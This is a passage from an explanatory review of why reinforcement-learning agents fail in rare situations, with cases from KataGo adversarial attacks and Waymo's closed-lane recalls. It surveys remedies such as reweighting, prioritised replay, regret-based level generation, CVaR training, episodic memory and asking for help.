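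KataGo nearly always lost to the original attack before the first repair. After training on that attack, it could resist it, but it failed against variants that human players find no harder to defend against. If we treat the original attack as the situation, the repair produced something like a stored answer. This comparison is rough, because the adversaries were trained to find whatever weakness remained, so they may have found gaps in an otherwise good rule.

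The experiments suggest that rarity was not the only cause of the weakness, and they do not show that it was a cause at all. In the nine-round repair, KataGo played 18% of its training games against an adversary and still did not learn a defence that held against new adversaries. The transformer failed too, which rules out the convolutional network as the explanation. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play contributed, since an opponent with the same blind spot never exploits it. They also think the training attacks were not varied enough, which fits the evidence that networks learn general rules from many different situations rather than from many repetitions of a few.

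### Automated driving in unusual road conditions

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that dangerous situations are hard to learn from because they are rare and also depend on a great many variables, such as weather, road layout and the behaviour of other people. Suppose only a small share ρ of the training data bears on safety, and the gradients from the rest average out to zero. The ordinary data then add noise without improving safety. If gradients are about equally large for both kinds of data, the variance of the estimated gradient satisfies

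variance using all the data ≥ (1/ρ) × variance using only the safety-critical data

When ρ is one in a million, the variance is at least a million times as large. Liu and Feng add that methods for correcting imbalance usually handle ratios below 1,000 to 1, while the ratio in driving often exceeds a million to 1. The problem also gets worse as the car gets safer, because it has fewer dangerous encounters to learn from. As they explain in their 2022 paper, the car needs to train on near misses as well as crashes, because near misses show how to avoid a crash.

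This argument applies equally to supervised, imitation and reinforcement learning. It explains why rare dangers are hard to learn from but does not identify the cause of any particular incident.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had repeated problems with closed roads in 2026. In June it recalled almost 4,000 cars because their software could fail to recognise construction zones and closed ramps on freeways, according to ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). Several cars had driven into closed zones in San Francisco and Phoenix.

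In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the department said that three cars had driven into construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions and that another had tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic. Days later, Waymo announced two more recalls, which covered all 4,488 of its cars, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One was for entering closed freeway lanes, and the other for failing to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Waymo attributed the closed-lane problem to unusual circumstances and said it knew of no collisions or injuries connected with it.

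These incidents show that a car can handle ordinary traffic well enough to carry passengers and still fail when the usual rules of the road are suspended. A car that follows the lane past a closure sign may be falling back on common behaviour, but confirming this would require knowing what the software detected and why it continued. Waymo does not appear to have published how much of this software it trained by reinforcement learning, or how many closed lanes and hand signals the training included. It is therefore unclear whether reinforcement learning or rarity caused the failures. A sensor error, an outdated map or a faulty hand-written rule could produce the same behaviour. Closed lanes are also rare only relative to all the miles driven. A fleet of thousands of cars will pass many of them, so a shortage of examples is a less obvious explanation for these failures than for a fatal crash.

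## Training and memory methods for rare situations

The remedy for failures in a rare situation depends on their cause. A robot with only five demonstrations of a task may need more. If a robot has many demonstrations but still heads for a more familiar object, it may need a different kind of training.

### Giving rare examples more weight

When common situations crowd out rare ones, the simplest correction is to give each rare example a larger weight in the gradient:

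w = desired share of training / actual share of experience

Suppose a situation makes up 0.1% of episodes, and the designers want it to count for half of training. Each rare episode then gets a weight of 500 and each ordinary one about 0.5. On average, this has the same effect as training on an even mixture, but the individual steps become very noisy. In a batch of 1,000 episodes, one is rare on average, and 37% of batches contain none. A standard measure of the information in a weighted batch is its effective size:

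(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

With one rare episode, this is 1,000² / 250,250, or about 4, so the gradient is about as noisy as one from four equally weighted episodes. Larger batches or smaller steps would reduce the noise but would also slow learning in common situations.

Resampling avoids such large weights by showing rare examples more often. In *Beyond the Majority*, a task with n demonstrations gets a share of training proportional to n^q, where q = 1 leaves the distribution unchanged and q = 0 gives every task an equal share. At the strongest setting tested, q = 0.25, the rarest task's share rises from 3% to 8%, and the most common task's share falls from 30% to 14%. The average success rate over all ten tasks was 27.1%, compared with 26.5% without resampling. This difference is small enough to be due to chance, and milder settings did not help either. Gains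 on rare tasks could have cancelled out losses on common ones in these averages.

Neither method can make up for scarce data, because neither adds information. Suppose an action succeeds half the time, but an agent has tried it three times and failed each time. Replaying those attempts 1,000 times only makes the agent more certain that the action doesn't work. It needs new attempts to correct the mistake.

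Weighting by hand also requires someone to know which situations are rare. Chan and colleagues argue that reweighting the Labyrinth's tasks by hand would be unsatisfactory, because the skew may be hard to identify in real applications. They suggest using quantities that the agent can observe, such as its prediction errors.

### Replaying surprising experience

Prioritised replay draws each experience from an agent's replay buffer with a probability proportional to |δ|^ω, where δ is the temporal-difference error and ω sets how strongly the method favours large errors. The agent therefore trains more often on experiences that it predicted badly, which may include many of the rare ones.

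The correction can be small compared with the imbalance. Suppose rare experiences make up 0.1% of the buffer and have errors ten times as large as the others. With ω = 0.6, the agent draws each of them about four times as often as an ordinary experience, so they still make up only about 0.4% of the experiences it trains on.

In the Playroom's putting task, the R2D2 agent with prioritised replay succeeded with 44% of the rarest objects. When Chan and colleagues removed prioritised replay, success fell to 36%. Success with all objects also fell, from 61% to 51%, so prioritisation did not help rare objects at the expense of common ones. The evidence is weak, because each condition had only three runs and rare-object scores typically varied by about eight points between runs. Making the prioritisation stronger made little difference.

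Surprise is also an imperfect guide to which experiences are useful. A random outcome stays surprising however often the agent replays it. An agent that always fails in some rare situation may learn to predict the failure, so its prediction error falls to zero. Prioritised replay would then stop drawing those experiences, even though the agent had not learned how to succeed.

### Generating rare situations

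When examples are scarce, designers can create more. In a simulator, for example, they can start thousands of episodes just before a closed lane and vary the weather, traffic and road layout. Without this variation, the agent would mostly learn about one particular closure.

Someone has to decide which rare cases to generate, and people tend to choose the ones they already know about. KataGo's developers added positions based on a known attack, and their program still lost to new versions of it. An automatic method could instead search for levels where the agent does badly, but the levels with the lowest scores may be impossible. Many environment-design methods therefore select levels by regret:

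regret in a level = best achievable return − the agent's return

| Level | Best achievable return | Agent's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary road | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Road with no way through | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Road with an unusual detour | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The detour has the highest regret, so the agent practises there. The ideal result is a minimax-regret policy, which makes the largest regret over all levels as small as possible. Rare levels count as much as common ones towards this goal, because the largest regret does not depend on how often its level occurs. If the largest regret is 0.1, the agent is within 0.1 of the best achievable return in every level that the generator can produce. In the cheese-finding task, methods of this kind corrected the agent's habit of going to the corner in some cases.

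The best achievable return is usually unknown. One estimate is the highest return the agent has earned in the level. But if the agent has always failed, the estimated regret is zero, and the method skips one of the levels the agent most needs to practise. A second agent can provide a better estimate, but only if it can solve the level.

Regret can also stay high on levels where more practice won't help. Suppose two roads look identical, but one requires a left turn and the other a right turn. The agent can't do well on both, so the method may keep selecting them and neglect levels where practice would help. Too much practice on unusual levels can also worsen performance on common ones, as it did for the networks that practised mostly rare digits.

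### Learning more from each encounter

An agent can learn more from a rare encounter if its network already has features for recognising what it sees. Reward provides little information for building these features, since an episode of the lifting task ends with a single 0 or 1. Chan and colleagues therefore added reconstruction losses, which train the agent's internal state to predict the current image and, in some versions, the instruction. The agent gets this signal at every step, even if it lifts the wrong object.

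The table lists success rates for all objects or maps, then for only the rarest ones. The baseline agent used IMPALA with an LSTM, a type of recurrent network.

| Agent | Lifting | Putting | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.65, 0.59 | 0.62, 0.49 | 0.69, 0.24 |
| Image reconstruction | 0.66, 0.62 | 0.67, 0.55 | 0.80, 0.29 |
| Image and instruction reconstruction | 0.64, 0.66 | 0.68, 0.58 | not applicable |
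| BYOL | 0.55, 0.53 | 0.62, 0.50 | 0.31, 0.03 |
| Transformer in place of LSTM | 0.46, 0.46 | 0.59, 0.43 | 0.82, 0.22 |

In the putting task, reconstructing both the image and the instruction raised success with the rarest objects from 0.49 to 0.58, and with all objects from 0.62 to 0.68. In the lifting task, it helped with the rarest objects but not on average across all objects.

In the Gridworld, image reconstruction raised the score on the training distribution from 0.85 to 0.99, but the agent still failed on about 70% of the rarest pairs. On rare Labyrinth tasks, reconstruction improved performance by only one or two percentage points. Chan and colleagues suggest that reconstruction helps most where the agent has to distinguish between objects, which matters less in the Labyrinth.

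Agents trained with BYOL as an additional signal did much worse than the baseline in the Gridworld. BYOL trains a network to predict its own internal description of an observation rather than the pixels. Chan and colleagues had not tuned it to the task, so their result does not rule out the approach.

### Copying a policy into a fresh network

Temporal-difference learning can leave a network treating similar states separately, because its early targets are uneven. Lyle and colleagues tried to undo this by distillation. They recorded the states a trained agent visited, then trained a new network to match the agent's probability for each action in those states. These targets stayed fixed, so the new network did not have to fit the uneven early ones.

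On Procgen, the original agents trained on only ten levels of each game. The copies' generalisation gap was as small as the originals' or smaller, and in five games, including Bigfish and Climber, the copies scored significantly higher on new levels. The benefit varied a lot between games. On Atari games, copies were more likely than the originals to keep choosing the same action when the researchers added noise to the image. This stability usually came with little loss of score in ordinary play, as copies trained to predict the original agent's actions matched or nearly matched its score in three of four games.

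Lyle and colleagues did not test rare situations separately. Distillation could help if the original agent had learned a good response but its network applied it too narrowly. But the copy learns from the original agent's experience, which is also skewed towards common situations. If the original agent reliably goes to the wrong object in a rare situation, the copy will learn to do that too.

### Reusing common demonstrations for rare tasks

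*Beyond the Majority* found that its robot often failed at rare tasks before reaching the object. The paper therefore turned demonstrations of common tasks into new demonstrations of reaching for rare objects. For example, it kept the part in which the arm approaches a bowl, replaced the bowl with a wine bottle, and labelled the result with an instruction to approach the bottle. It also reworded the original instructions to name the approach first and the rest of the task second.

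The average success rate rose from 26.5% to 36.1% in simulation and from 39.1% to 54.1% on a real robot, and common tasks improved too. New demonstrations and new wording were both necessary, since the demonstrations alone gave 26.9% and the wording alone gave 26.0%. Adding six demonstrations per task worked better than adding nine, perhaps because too many partial demonstrations give the later steps too little weight in training. The method only adds examples of approaching objects, not of later actions such as fitting a bottle into a rack.

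*Evidence-Guided Counterfactual Learning for Long-Tailed Robotic Policies* tries instead to make the robot rely more on the object named in the instruction. During training, it finds the tenth of the image that most influences how the network connects the instruction to an action, as judged by the network's attention scores. It hides that part and makes a second prediction. It then subtracts 0.3 times the second prediction from the first and trains the result to match the correct action. This additional training has a weight of

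(N_max − N) / (N_max − N_min)

where N is the number of demonstrations of the task, and N_max and N_min are the largest and smallest numbers for any task. The weight is 0 for the most common task and 1 for the rarest. The method makes training slower but adds no computation when the robot acts.

The study compared this method with augmentation, the approach from *Beyond the Majority*, on the same ten tasks. Grouping its results by number of demonstrations gives these average success rates:

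| Tasks | Demonstrations of each | Neither method | Augmentation | Stronger visual evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three most common | 19–46 | 60.1% | 68.7% | 74.5% |
| Four in between | 8–15 | 44.8% | 52.1% | 59.0% |
| Three rarest | 5–7 | 16.2% | 11.3% | 23.5% |

Strengthening visual evidence raised average success across all ten tasks from 40.8% to 53.0%, but success rose by 14 points on the three most common tasks and by only 7 on the three rarest. Most of the gain on the rarest tasks came from putting a wine bottle on the cabinet, where success rose from 38% to 54%. Success at putting the bottle on the rack rose only from 0% to 2.4%.

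Augmentation raised success on nine of the ten tasks, but success at putting the wine bottle on the cabinet fell from 38% to 21%, which lowered the average for the three rarest tasks. A higher overall average can therefore hide a loss on a task that the method is meant to improve. On two real robots, strengthening visual evidence had a higher success rate than augmentation with the same network (25.7% against 17.3% on one, and 26.0% against 19.3% on the other), but the study did not test a policy trained without either method on these robots.

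### Training on the worst outcomes

All these methods can leave the agent with the aim of a high average return. Risk-averse methods change that aim. A common choice is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return in the worst fraction α of episodes. If VaR_α is the return at the upper edge of that fraction, then for continuously varying returns

CVaR_α = E[R | R ≤ VaR_α]

where R is the return and E is the average. Consider two policies with five equally likely outcomes each, and let α be 0.4, so that CVaR is the average of the worst two outcomes:

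| Policy | Five returns | Average | CVaR | Average after capping returns at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | −20, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 4 | −5 | −1.6 |
| Careful | 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.8 |

The fast policy has a higher average but a lower CVaR than the careful one. Training for CVaR can therefore lower performance in common situations, which may be worthwhile if the worst outcome is a serious crash.

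A betting game in *Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a strategy's average result can differ from its worst results. The agent starts with 16 tokens and makes six bets, each with an 80% chance of winning the amount staked. If it always bets everything, it ends with an average of 268 tokens but has a 74% chance of ending with none. Never betting always leaves it with 16 tokens, which is a much lower average but a much better result in the worst fifth of games.

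The usual training method runs a batch of episodes and learns only from the worst fraction α. At α = 0.05, it discards 95% of the episodes. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calculates that this reduces learning efficiency by a factor of 1/α, or 20 here. Sampling directly from the worst episodes would recover that factor, but it requires some control over the conditions that produce bad outcomes.

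Discarding good episodes also prevents the agent from learning from its successes. The update for each remaining episode is proportional to R − VaR_α. If all the worst episodes have the same return, this difference is zero and the agent learns nothing from the batch.

Mead and colleagues keep every episode but cap its return R at a value C. The agent then maximises the average of min(R, C), which stops very good outcomes from making up for very bad ones. They prove that this gives a policy with the best possible CVaR if C equals that policy's VaR_α. In the table, the cap of 3 gives the careful policy the higher average while still using all five outcomes. The correct cap is unknown at the start of training, so the method estimates it from recent episodes. Mead and colleagues report that their method consistently outperformed earlier ones in several simulated tasks.

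*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) adds a second way to calculate CVaR. CVaR is the average of the return levels, or quantiles, that mark off the worst 1%, 2% and so on, up to α. An agent can learn these levels step by step from all its episodes, much as it learns ordinary value estimates. Luo and Delage report that adding this calculation substantially improves on the usual CVaR method.

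Even an efficient CVaR method may not focus on a particular rare situation. If an agent fails in 5% of ordinary episodes, and these failures are as bad as those in a situation that occurs once in 10,000 episodes, ordinary failures will make up almost all of the worst 5%. Even if the rare failures were much worse, α would have to be around 0.0001 for them to dominate. The usual method would then discard 9,999 of every 10,000 episodes. CVaR also gives weight to episodes that go badly whatever the agent does, whereas regret does not.

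### Memory that lasts beyond an episode

Updates for common situations can overwrite what an agent learned from a rare one. An episodic memory is one way to prevent this, because it stores individual experiences outside the network's weights. A transformer alone does not provide such a memory. In the tests by Chan and colleagues, the transformer could use only the current episode, so it could not look up a rare object from an earlier one. The transformer improved the overall score in the Gridworld but did not help with the rarest objects in any of the three tasks in the table.

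Fernandes, Kaushik and colleagues (2025), in *Momentum Boosted Episodic Memory for Improving Learning in Long-Tailed RL Environments*, built an agent that keeps selected experiences from earlier episodes. To find rare ones, they train its network to match each image with an altered copy that has added noise and a missing patch. They then track a moving average of the matching error:

m_new = β × m_old + (1 − β) × current error

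If an image's average stays high, the network has probably had little training on it. The agent moves such experiences into its long-term memory, along with the state of its LSTM at the time. When it later encounters something similar, it retrieves the closest matches and feeds a weighted average of their LSTM states back into the network.

The table gives success rates on the training distribution, on all situations weighted equally, and on the rarest situations. The tests were smaller than those of Chan and colleagues, except for 3DWorld, a new environment with seven maps and five objects in each map.

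| Test | Without memory | With memory | With memory that favours rare experiences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld, 10 maps and 10 objects | 88.3%, 41.1%, 0.0% | 92.9%, 51.2%, 25.0% | 98.5%, 66.3%, 25.2% |
| 3DWorld | 95.9%, 65.6%, 33.3% | 97.3%, 74.3%, 42.6% | 99.2%, 80.1%, 55.6% |
| Labyrinth, six tasks | 63.3%, 27.9%, 5.0% | 68.5%, 45.3%, 23.1% | 71.3%, 54.2%, 32.2% |

Memory improved performance in common and rare situations in all three environments. The percentages for the rarest situations are less certain than they appear. In the Gridworld, the rarest fifth of objects on the rarest fifth of maps gives only four pairs, so a score of 25% probably means that the agent could solve one of them. Selecting rare experiences did not raise that score, although it improved the average over all pairs.

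The rare score also depended heavily on how many matches the agent retrieved. It was 0% with 2 or 8 matches, 50% with 16, and 25% with 32. The Labyrinth test had only six tasks, so its rarest fifth is about one task. Memory looks promising, but these experiments are too small to show how reliably it works in rare situations.

### Stored cases for language-based agents

A language-based agent can store past cases without changing its weights at all. In Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning*, each stored case contains a short description of the situation, the action taken and the return that followed. When the agent has to act, it retrieves similar cases and estimates the advantage of each possible action:

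A = average return after that action − average return over all retrieved cases

It then adds β × A to the language model's score for the action, where β controls how much influence the memory has.

In one example, the agent has to find customer reviews on a shop's administration website. The model gives "Catalog" a score of 0.90 and "Marketing" 0.70, but on this site the reviews are under "Marketing". After retrieval from memory, the score for "Catalog" falls to 0.40 and the score for "Marketing" rises to 1.40. If these were the only two options, the probability of choosing "Catalog" would fall from 55% to 27%. The memory can correct a habit that makes sense on most websites but is wrong on this one.

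On WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites, agents attempted each task five times in a row. On the fifth attempt, the success rate was 36.3% for an agent without memory, 43.0% for one with transcripts of past attempts in its prompt, and 51.4% for one that used the stored returns. Stored cases from other tasks also helped. With no cases from the task itself, success rose from 36.4% to 55.0% on a discussion site, but only from 37.3% to 38.7% on GitLab, a site for managing code.

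Li and colleagues did not specifically test rare situations, where their method could do badly because it averages returns across past cases. Suppose an agent retrieves eight cases in which it took the same action. It succeeded in seven common cases and failed in the one most similar to its current situation. The average return is 7/8, so the failure has little effect on the agent's choice. The method also depends on another language model to judge which past actions were useful, and it can choose only among actions that the original model proposes.

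*A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that condense past episodes into general facts and reusable skills instead of only storing individual cases. This could help an agent apply one experience more widely, but a summary of many episodes could leave out the single exception that the agent needs to remember.

### Asking for help or stopping

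An agent that has no reliable response may still avoid harm if it hands over to a person. Asking is worthwhile when

failure probability × cost of failure > cost of asking

If a failure is 1,000 times as bad as a request for help, the agent should ask for help whenever its chance of failing is above 0.1%. It would need about 3,000 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the chance is below 0.1%. It can't have that many trials of a situation it has seen only a few times, so it has to rely on indirect signs, such as how unfamiliar the situation looks.

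Even a good detector of unfamiliar situations can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a situation comes up once in 10,000 episodes, and the detector recognises it 95% of the time but also wrongly flags 1% of ordinary episodes. In a million episodes, it would raise 95 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. The agent would often interrupt ordinary work, and the people answering its requests might stop taking them seriously. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%.

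Current signals fall well short of this. Disagreement between agents in CoinRun, the stated confidence of language-based agents and KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning all had serious limits as warnings of failure.

An ordinary road in strange light can also look unfamiliar without needing a new response. Situations that look familiar but do need a new response are more dangerous. In the altered chameleon puzzle, almost every word is familiar, but one changed number makes the usual answer wrong. A detector that measures only how unusual an input looks would probably miss the change.

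Stopping is not always safe. A web agent can usually pause before it sends a payment, but a car that stops in a freeway lane may cause a crash. It needs to slow down, find a safe place and pull over, possibly in bad weather or heavy traffic. The car will seldom have to do this in ordinary driving, so its designers need to give it practice.
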